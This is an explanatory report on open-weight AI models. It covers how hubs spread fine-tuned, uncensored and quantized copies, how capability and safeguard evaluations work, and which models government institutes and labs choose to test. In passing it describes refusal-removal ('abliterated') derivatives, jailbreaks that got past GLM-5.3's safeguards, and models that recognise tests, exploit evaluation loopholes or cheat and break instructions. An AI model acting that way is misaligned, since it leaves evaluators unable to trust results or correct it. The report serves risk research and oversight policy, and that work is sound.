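# Which open AI models are tested for safety, and how popularity affects the choice

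## Open models, their modified copies and the tests applied to them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training, and they determine how the model answers a question. A company that keeps its weights private, as Anthropic does with Claude, can monitor how people use the model, ban accounts or withdraw the model, but it gives up these controls if it publishes the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such a release as irreversible. Even if a website deletes its own copy, nobody can recall the copies already on other people's computers.

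Many people call these models "open source", but most are not fully open source. Open source software comes with its source code and a licence that puts few limits on users, whereas AI developers mostly publish the weights and hold back the training data and training code. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them includes the account of training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. The weights are still enough to run, alter or test a model. A university group can examine an open model without asking its developer for permission, so if most open models go untested, the reason is not lack of access.

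Most people get open models from a hub, a site that hosts models for download. Hugging Face, the best known, had more than 3 million public models at the end of November 2026, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Other hubs include Ollama's registry, which serves people who run models on their own machines, the Chinese site ModelScope, and Civitai, which specialises in image generation. The "models" on these sites are more precisely called checkpoints, each a specific saved set of weights. A model family such as Alibaba's Qwen3 includes checkpoints of many sizes, even without counting copies modified outside the company. Testers examine individual checkpoints, but readers can easily assume the results apply to the whole family.

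### From a developer's release to a laptop

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and a larger model in August 2025. They were its first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019. The gpt-oss-20b model is small, with roughly 20 billion parameters, and its licence lets anyone modify it and share the result.

A company that wants gpt-oss-20b to draft contracts can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples, and then upload the resulting checkpoint to a hub under a new name. A checkpoint made from another is called a derivative, and the original is its parent model. Another method, which takes less computing power, leaves the parent's weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the user loads on top of the parent. An adapter does nothing by itself, so testers have to test it together with its parent.

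A hobbyist who likes the contract model's precision and another derivative's prose might then merge the two, combining their weights into one checkpoint. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a guide for people who upload models, gives the example of merging two seven-billion-parameter models, InfinityRP and Layla. The parent models may have had quite different safety training, and test results for either one do not establish how the merged model behaves.

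Developers train most chat models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon. A model's safeguards are these trained refusals and any outside filters that screen questions and answers. The filters work only where the developer controls access, so they don't apply when someone downloads the weights and runs the model themselves. The downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but a user can remove them. An uncensored model is a derivative whose maker deliberately removed the refusals. The word "abliterated", common in the names of such models, refers to one way of doing this, by editing the weights directly. Bengio and colleagues point out that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is with highly motivated malicious actors. Hubs weaken that reassurance somewhat, because once one skilled person has removed the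 safeguards and uploaded the result, everyone else can download it.

Quantizing a model means storing its weights at lower precision so that it needs less memory. OpenAI published gpt-oss-20b already quantized, small enough to run in 16 gigabytes of memory, and the model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b* gives two short commands that download and start it through Ollama. According to the page for Red Hat's *gpt-oss-20b*, a re-upload of the model by another company, all the evaluations used this same format, so someone running it on a laptop has the version that OpenAI tested. With many other models, a third party makes the quantized copy after the developer has finished testing. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises uploaders to put quantized versions in a separate repository, link them to the parent and document any differences in performance. However, a model could lose some of its refusals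 without any change in an ordinary performance score.

Tracing a derivative back to its parent depends largely on the uploader, who can name the parent in a field of the model card, a description file that accompanies the model. Hugging Face uses this field to infer whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers 1.86 million models on the site and reports that about a third had no model card.

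Where uploaders did name the parents, the researchers could draw family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, a language model, had 146 derivatives in their snapshot. Eighteen came directly from IBM's release, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies. The other 128 all descend from two of the five fine-tunes. A laboratory that tested IBM's release and every one of its direct derivatives would have examined 19 checkpoints out of 147. Laufer and colleagues also found that, across the site, model cards get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text further down such trees, so anyone checking a later copy has less information about it. This doesn't prove that the later copies are dangerous, and a quantized copy may behave almost exactly like its parent.

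### Three checks that people confuse

"Tested for safety" can refer to any of three procedures, and a model can do well on one of them and badly on another.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, including dangerous tasks. In mid-2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one on two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short hacking tasks, from some that a data analyst might manage to others that require ten years' experience in cybersecurity. The model gets five attempts at each task and can use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The second is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must break into on its own. One range involves a 32-step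 attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model attempted it ten times.

The computing for this is cheap. A full-length run on the range cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with the closed Claude models that AISI used for comparison. Ten runs with an open model would therefore cost about $12 to $460. These figures exclude the time of the experts who built the range, which must cost far more. Harder questions also cost more to answer. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

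Capability evaluations can underestimate or overestimate a model. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. But its ranges have no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-guarded company. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. The headline of Pogorelec (2026), *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, suggests that a high score can also mislead. The article covers tests by the security firm Irregular, in which the model carried out multi-stage attacks but violated its instructions in separate evaluations. Tests of hacking skill also don't measure what a model knows about other subjects, such as pathogens.

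In a safeguard evaluation, testers send a model harmful requests and record whether it refuses. They may ask directly or use jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round refusals. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the comparison favours any company that can keep filters on its own servers, so the contrast with Claude deserves some caution. The weakness of refusals in open models is easier to believe, because AISI also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its own evaluations. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusal.

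Prices for safeguard evaluations are hard to find. The computing ought to cost less than a long cyber range run, since many of the exchanges can be short, but people have to write the requests, devise ways around the safeguards and judge the answers. A more serious limitation is that the result applies only to the checkpoint the developer released. Someone can publish an uncensored derivative within days of an open-weight model passing, and the result won't cover that derivative.

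A developer can test what harmful modified copies of a model could do before anyone else makes them, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models. The company fine-tuned the models as a malicious user might after release, then measured the altered versions' capabilities. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI reported that these versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. One such test covers many later copies if the company imitated attackers well, but fewer if someone finds better training data or a better method.

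A file scan automatically searches an uploaded file for malicious code. Scans exist because some file formats for weights can carry instructions that run on the user's computer as soon as the model loads. On Hugging Face, the file list for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b* shows the word "Safe" beside individual files, including the licence file. The label means that the scan found no malicious code in the file, so an uncensored model in a clean file could get the same label. Scans are free for the uploader and, because they are automatic, can cover millions of files, which neither of the other checks can do. They can miss malicious code that they do not recognise, and they do not test how the model behaves.

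### How capable open models are

Open models trail the best closed ones by a few months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the delay by taking an open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finding the first publicly available closed model that had matched it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Measured this way, the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The method also leaves out models that closed laboratories have built but not released.

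Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The choice of test questions seems to matter more than the choice of index. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten where they were private. One likely explanation is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers tune their models towards them. If so, the headline figures slightly understate how far open models lag.

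In cybersecurity, open models lag closed ones by more than Raschka's three months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated the lag at six to seven months by placing GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking ability. AISI's estimate in July was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In a later round of tests, reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI found that Moonshot's model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new cyber ranges. AISI judged that the gap had stayed about the same.

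Even with a steady gap, the abilities of open models keep rising. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Five months later Fasano and colleagues described an open model with strong abilities of the same kind and safeguards that hardly worked. The lag gives defenders time to repair their systems before anyone with enough hardware can use such abilities.

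Hardware limits who can run the largest open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), about 150 times as many as gpt-oss-20b, and is too large to run on an ordinary laptop. Smaller models later reach similar performance, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in August 2025 that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. At any given moment, though, the most capable open model is probably not the one people run on their laptops, so a tester with limited time has to choose which to examine.

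AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open model at the time of its release. This is a sensible rule for an institute that wants to know how far the frontier has moved, but it would never select a fourth-generation derivative of Granite 3.1. Which models do other testers choose, and besides capability, how much do download counts, publicity and country of origin affect their choice? Does it matter that the rest go untested, or do little-known copies add so little to what a malicious user can already get from the famous models that testers are right to skip them?

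## Hub statistics: how downloads and attention are distributed

Hugging Face publishes a report on its site every few months. The latest, Reynolds's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), came out on 30 November. According to 凤凰网, users created about 2 million new repositories in the first ten months of the year. A repository is the page and files that make up one upload, which can be a model, a dataset or a small web application. In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories, so the supply of checkpoints no longer depends only on how many people upload them.

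Most models on Hugging Face are rarely downloaded. According to the site's summer report of August 2026, it had 2.96 million models, and 85.6% of them had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. About 44,000 repositories, or 1.5% of the total, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Two outside accounts repeat these figures, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, on a Chinese financial news site, and *State of Open Models in 2026*, from the analyst firm theCUBE Research. Testers can't safely assume that the other 98% of repositories pose almost no risk, because downloads are an unreliable measure of use, use is an unreliable measure of risk, and the counts themselves have problems.

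### Half of all models, or 85.6%?

In March, Hugging Face's spring report (2026) put the share of models with under 200 downloads at only about half. That figure matches older data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. It excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which made up 55% of the 1.88 million total and left 851,000.

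New uploads explain only part of the rise. Even if all 1.08 million models the site gained between the two counts had fewer than 200 downloads, they and the 1.03 million already below that line would make up 71% of the total, well short of 85.6%. The summer figures also leave only about 426,000 models with 200 or more downloads, half as many as Longpre and colleagues found a year earlier. A model's lifetime download total cannot go down, and deletions could explain some of the drop but hardly all of it.

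So the two teams almost certainly counted differently. Longpre and colleagues counted one download per user per day, whereas the site's public figures include repeats. That difference should have led the summer report to find more models above 200 downloads, but it found fewer. The explanation may be which files count as a download, though this is a guess. A repository can hold dozens of files, and a counter that looks for one particular file would record nothing for a repository without it. Longpre and colleagues' list of most-downloaded models includes repositories named "misc", "dependencies" and "fav_models", which sound more like folders of parts than models. For now, the share is 55% or 86%, depending on the counting rule. The discrepancy matters less to a tester than it might seem, because the models that Longpre and colleagues left out had only 2.4% of downloads between them.

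Hugging Face made a more serious mistake in the spring report, where it wrote that the top 200 models, or 0.01% of the total, take 49.6% of all downloads. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* has since repeated the claim. In Longpre and colleagues' paper, 49.6% is the share of downloads that went to 2,875 different models, which were all the models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one of 265 weeks. The spring report's four authors all worked on that paper too, so the "top 200" is very probably a slip in summarising it and not a separate finding.

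### What a download count measures

all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is a small embedding model that turns text into a list of numbers so that software can search by meaning. Hugging Face recorded 1.55 billion downloads of it in the first seven months of 2026. Longpre and colleagues, who counted each user once a day, found 2.2 billion downloads over five years for all 851,000 models in their study. The difference comes from machines fetching the same model repeatedly, since people clicking a download button could not account for it.

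Developers commonly set up automated tests that run whenever someone changes the code, and every run may download the model again. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, which automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M for its own tests, although few people use OPT-125M for anything else. To filter out these downloads, they often count only downloads made within a year of the model's creation. They argue that a better or more efficient model usually exists after a year, and that later downloads come largely from outdated software that loads old models without any real use.

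theCUBE Research reads the same traffic quite differently, as a sign of real adoption. On this view a company built the embedding model into its search system years ago, and the system still depends on it. There is something to both readings. An old embedding model may well do useful work in thousands of companies, and the one-year filter throws that work away. But if a system fetches the model every time it starts, the raw count measures restarts more than users.

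A download count can also greatly understate how much a model is used. A company that hosts a model for others needs to download it only once, and may then answer millions of requests from people who never visit Hugging Face. Hubs cannot record this use, but some of it appears in figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Mozilla found that eight of OpenRouter's ten busiest models in August 2026, by volume of text, were open-weight, and seven of the eight were Chinese. On 3 August, DeepSeek overtook Google as the developer with the most requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks. Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter's figures but decided not to use them, because the service has a limited selection of models and users, and over-represents models that people cannot reach through a hosted service elsewhere.

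Re-uploads split a model's popularity among many pages. Among models created in the year to August 2025, copies from lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models in more convenient formats, took 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. Two of the ten most-downloaded models created that year were quantized copies of small chat models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Qwen. Neither original release made the top ten. A tester who examined only the originals would have missed the versions that more people were downloading.

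Longpre and colleagues sometimes credit such a download to the uploader and sometimes to the developer of the parent model, and regard both choices as valid. The choice affects any claim about national origin. They credit Chinese developers with 17.1% of downloads in the most recent year, just ahead of the United States with 15.8%, while Hugging Face's spring report puts the Chinese share at 41%. A likely reason for the gap is that a copy of Qwen made by an American volunteer counts as Chinese under one rule but not the other. Companies' share of downloads fell from around 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated individuals, such as this volunteer, rose from 17% to 39%.

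Repackaging is also growing faster than the site as a whole. In the first seven months of 2026, the number of model repositories rose by 21.5%. 华尔街见闻 reports that the number using GGUF, a file format for running models on local hardware, rose by 464%. Few of the ten biggest model families come with official GGUF versions, so volunteers make many of them. People download GGUF copies of Qwen about 39.6 million times a month, nearly twice as often as GGUF copies of Google's Gemma.

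These counts exclude Ollama's registry, ModelScope and Civitai, so they miss many hobbyists and probably much of the use inside China. They also miss privately shared copies, and uploaders of malicious files can inflate their own numbers.

### Unequal, but without a dominant model

Longpre and colleagues applied two standard economic measures of market concentration to Hugging Face. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared market shares. It runs from near 0, when many small competitors divide the market, to 1, when one competitor has all of it. The Gini coefficient is the average absolute difference in downloads between two models picked at random (possibly the same model twice), divided by twice the mean number of downloads. It runs from 0, when every model has the same number of downloads, to nearly 1, when one model out of a great many has them all.

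If a hub has four models, one with 70 downloads and three with 10 each, the HHI is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. The average difference is 22.5 downloads and the mean is 25, so the Gini coefficient is 22.5 ÷ 50 = 0.45. If people then upload another 96 models that nobody downloads, the HHI stays at 0.52, because a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. The Gini coefficient rises to 0.98, even though nobody's choice of model has changed.

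Hugging Face resembles the larger hub, except that no model has close to 70% of downloads. The top 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, so the Gini coefficient across models must be at least 0.992 − 0.015, or 0.977, and differences within the two groups push it higher. But the HHI across models must be tiny. Among models created in the year to August 2025, DeepSeek-R1 had the largest share of downloads at 2.8% and the tenth model had 0.8%, which keeps the index below 0.01. The low HHI is the bigger problem for testers, because even if they ignore the unused models that make up most of the site, testing a handful of models can't cover most of what people download.

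Concentration looks different when measured by country or developer instead of by model. Longpre and colleagues put the HHI "at the national and developer level" at around 0.3 and 0.6 in 2021, but they seem to have the two numbers in the wrong order. The United States had over 60% of downloads in that period, which alone contributes more than 0.36 to the national index. The top three developers had 40% to 60% between them, which is too little to produce an index of 0.6. The shares fit the reverse order, around 0.6 for countries and 0.3 for developers.

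Downloads became less concentrated after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, when thousands of hobbyists began to publish their own variants. They began to concentrate again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen became more popular. Downloads are still much more concentrated by account than by individual model. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* reports that the top 50 accounts receive 80.22% of all downloads. An institute could plausibly keep in touch with 50 organisations, but not follow 44,000 repositories.

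### Likes and downloads go to different models

Hugging Face users can also "like" a model, a free way to show others that they have noticed it. During the first seven months of 2026, only one model was in both the top 25 by downloads and the top 25 by likes. No model released in 2026 made the top 25 by downloads, and 13 of the 25 dated from 2022.

The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 5,156 likes, or about one for every 300,000 downloads, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 had one for every 60. The comparison is slightly skewed because Kimi K3 came out in July and had little time to accumulate downloads, but the ratios differ by a factor of 5,000.

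More recent releases fit the same pattern. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, gained more than 13,000 likes in its first month, the fastest rise the site had recorded. American company Thinking Machines' Inkling-2-Mini set the record for a Western model, with 6,921 likes in 13 days. 凤凰网 reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, another prominent August release, had 2.44 million downloads by the time of the fall report. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 would get that many downloads in about eight hours at its average rate from earlier in the year.

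Interest also fades quickly. Engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average and peaks almost immediately after release, according to Hugging Face's spring report, which cites *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* by Choksi and colleagues. Qwen3.8-27B had just under 19,000 likes after nearly three months, about two-thirds of them from the first month. But people can keep using a model long after they stop talking about it, particularly if they built it into a product in those first weeks. A safety evaluation published two months after release will miss most of the publicity but could still be useful to those users.

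Size accounts for much of the difference between likes and downloads. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters have 83% of all-time downloads, and those with over 100 billion have 1%. In 2026 so far, models above 70 billion parameters have received 3% of downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that the mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. The median downloaded model in 2025 was therefore about a fiftieth the size of gpt-oss-20b, which fits on a laptop.

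The share of downloads that goes to large models varies widely by developer. Among Chinese developers, models above 70 billion parameters account for almost all of MiniMax's downloads, 88% of Moonshot's and 55% of DeepSeek's, but they account for almost none of Google's or Microsoft's. Alibaba offers Qwen in many sizes, and theCUBE Research puts its downloads at about 55 times Moonshot's. According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, five Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters had more downloads in December 2025 than all the models it tracks from OpenAI, Mistral AI, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax combined.

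These totals exaggerate the advantage of small models, partly because developers release so many more of them. The ATOM Project, which tracks the adoption of open models, adjusts for this with its Relative Adoption Metric, which compares the leading models in each size class. By this comparison, according to Hugging Face's spring report, the median top-ten model with 1 to 9 billion parameters gets only about four times as many downloads as models above 100 billion. Automated systems also inflate the counts of small models, so the real difference in use may be even smaller. A successful large model therefore has a substantial following, even though large models as a group account for very little of the site's total downloads.

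### What testing the top 200 would reach

If a safety institute tested the 200 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, it would cover one model in every 14,800, or 0.007% of the site. A fair guess is that these models account for between a fifth and a half of downloads. Their share must be below 49.6%, since it took 2,875 models to reach that figure. It is probably well above 16%, the share of the ten most-downloaded models in Longpre and colleagues' all-time list after filtering for automated traffic.

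The institute then sends its first batch of harmful requests, but most of the 200 models cannot answer because they are not text generators. They include embedding models, which return numbers, and image classifiers, which return labels. When the AI vendor MoClaw listed the 1,000 most-downloaded models in 2026, 222 were text generators. At that rate, the institute's list would contain about 44. Fewer would be chat models, because the category includes models like OPT-125M, which continue a piece of text but were not trained to hold a conversation or refuse a request.

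Weighting by downloads gives a similar result. Text generators made up 22% of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' group of 2,875 models, so testing all of them would cover about 11% of all downloads on the site.

Coverage figures for chat models should be based only on downloads of chat models, and the same tests would then cover a much larger share. The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has roughly a billion downloads, but it can't produce instructions for a weapon, so those downloads don't belong in the total when the concern is that a chatbot might help an attacker. Image generators, which accounted for 23% of downloads in 2025, do need tests, but different ones, such as whether they will produce fake sexual images of real people.

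Testing models further down the download ranking soon takes a lot of work. If 22% of the 44,000 repositories that account for nearly all downloads were text generators, there would be roughly 10,000 to test, many of them copies of one another.

Choosing models by downloads would also lead the institute away from the most capable ones. It would spend much of its time on small models from 2022 and might never test GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI picked for their hacking ability. Choosing by likes would probably lead it to new and powerful models sooner, but it would neglect the small Qwen models and quantized copies that people download far more often.

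## Evaluation reports: which open models institutes, laboratories and companies test

Government institutes and AI laboratories mostly test whichever new open model looks most capable, particularly at hacking, and over the past year that model has usually come from China. They rarely choose a model because many people download it. Security companies also test well-known older models, but they don't seem to choose by downloads either.

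The US government's evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek releases with models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 measures, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. In July 2026 it published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* and, six days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, written jointly with the UK government's institute, UK AISI.

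Cisco, which makes network equipment and sells AI security software, tested eight models in a single study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025).

### Who tested what, and how soon

| Model | Evaluator | Time from release to report | Reason stated or implied | Downloads a reason? | Derivative tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | CAISI, as Longterm Wiki summarises it | About 250, 125 and 40 days | Spread of Chinese AI | Adoption, yes | No |
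| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | 36 days | Most capable Chinese model | No, reported as low | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | About a month at most | Most capable Chinese model so far | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 31 days | Probably the most capable open-weight model | No | Compressed copy only |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | 30 to 41 days, and about three months | Candidates for the most cyber-capable open-weight model | No | No |
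| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 7 days | Moonshot's latest model | No | No |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic (Fasano and colleagues) | 35 days | Strong hacking ability, weak safeguards | No | Probably, with safeguards removed |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | 52 and 65 days | Top open-weight model on its hacking index | No | None reported |
| Eight models | Cisco (Chang and colleagues) | About 3 to 16 months | None | No | No |

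These reports cover 15 different checkpoints, on a site with about 3 million. A few more models appear in them as comparisons.

Of the institutes, only AISI states why it chose a model. CAISI's reports present the model's high rank as a finding rather than as a reason for testing it, so the reasons in the table are partly inferred. The times run from the release of the weights, except for Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had not yet published. AISI published its comparison after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July but before the weights were due, so the time is given as a range of 30 to 41 days. According to *GLM-5.3*, from the Italian technology site noze, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline.

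Most of the government reports came out within the six weeks or so during which people pay attention to a new open model. Epoch AI's came later. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, when CAISI completed the assessment, but CAISI published it on 17 July and quotes Z.ai's market value on that day (CAISI, 2026). Using the date on the cover would therefore understate the time to publication by nine days.

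The fastest report, by UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3, covers the least. They published it a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the deadline for releasing the weights. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on one benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. In each, the model receives a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Less than a week earlier, CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark in a separate report, so a gap of two or three points between models in different reports may mean very little.

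On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks. Publication four days before the weights' release gave Moonshot an opportunity, in principle, to strengthen the safeguards, though that is very little time to retrain a model.

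### A model that few people downloaded

Kimi K2 Thinking is a good test of whether popularity decides which models are evaluated. A month after its release, people had downloaded it from Hugging Face only 10% as often as DeepSeek R1 at the same age, and less than 5% as often as gpt-oss. CAISI reported these figures and, in the same document, called the model the most capable from any Chinese developer. The model came out on 6 November and CAISI evaluated it that month, so the one-month figures can't have influenced the choice. CAISI may have looked at earlier counts, but there is little reason to think they made the model look popular.

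gpt-oss had over twenty times as many downloads in its first month, yet it appears in CAISI's report only as a comparison. It was not obviously worse at hacking than the Chinese models that CAISI chose to evaluate. On two hacking benchmarks, CVE-Bench and Cybench, gpt-oss solved 42.2% and 49.5% of the tasks, while DeepSeek V3.1 solved 36.7% and 40.0%. Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on CVE-Bench, with 50.5%, and lost to it on Cybench, with 40.0%.

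DeepSeek V3.1 did better than gpt-oss at software engineering, science and mathematics, so a rule based on overall capability could still favour the Chinese model, but nationality is a simpler explanation for the choice. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that CAISI evaluate leading Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions, and CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking includes such a test. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, and with 7% in English.

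CAISI may also examine American open models without publishing the results. A voluntary federal programme for reviewing new models apparently leaves out open-weight ones, as *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) points out.

Popularity probably did matter in CAISI's decision to test DeepSeek's R1. When CAISI published its evaluation in September 2025, R1 was eight months old and DeepSeek had since released two stronger models. R1 also scored lowest on both hacking benchmarks in CAISI's later comparison of seven models. An evaluator interested only in the most dangerous model would have skipped it. But among models created in the year to August 2025, R1 had the largest share of downloads on Hugging Face, and Longterm Wiki reports that CAISI treated the worldwide adoption of Chinese AI after DeepSeek's rise as a national security consideration.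 CAISI also tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which was not as widely used, because it was new, capable and Chinese.

### When capability and nationality point to the same model

AISI's rule for choosing models led it to two Chinese models, although the rule does not mention nationality. Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body within the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, also evaluated GLM-5.3, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Epoch AI concentrated on the same model. As long as nearly all the leading open models are Chinese, selecting models by capability produces almost the same list as selecting them by nationality.

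If an American open model took the lead, the institutes' response would help to distinguish between the two explanations. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, currently trails Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an evaluator that tests only the leader would skip Ergo regardless of where it was made.

"Capability" in these reports mostly means skill at programming and hacking. AISI's comparison covers only these skills. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions and measured how often it answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of these questions than the American models and fewer than the other Chinese ones.

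An average open model fine-tuned on research about pathogens might be unusually dangerous in that narrow field but unremarkable at programming. It would not lead the overall rankings or the hacking benchmarks, so an institute that chooses models by those measures would have no reason to test it. Testing the most capable model works well for a developer's flagship release, which tends to improve at many things at once, but less well for derivatives, whose makers often want to improve one thing.

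### Capability as the developer advertises it

An evaluator can't be sure which model is the most capable until it has tested the candidates, so it presumably draws up a shortlist from developers' announcements, public benchmarks and what other people say about the models. Publicity can therefore affect the choice even if nobody looks at download counts.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities and restricted early access to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Such scores depend on details that rarely appear in headlines. For another benchmark, ExploitGym, noze noticed in the footnotes that Z.ai had adjusted each model's time limit according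 to how fast it generates text.

DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both roughly two months old. CAISI, the government evaluator, found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not select them to make DeepSeek look bad, and some of them were not public. DeepSeek's claims may have drawn attention to V4 Pro, but the model was still worth evaluating because it was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had tested.

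Evaluators may test a model even when its developer publishes no hacking results. Z.ai published none for GLM-5.2, though it described the model as the strongest open-source one on standard coding benchmarks. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, evaluated the model within nine days of its release. By then, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had called it the latest Chinese model to capture Silicon Valley's attention.

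A little-known derivative has none of these advantages. Its maker may publish no benchmark results, and journalists don't cover its release. Evaluators could miss it even if it were better than its parent model at some dangerous task.

### Six reports on GLM-5.3

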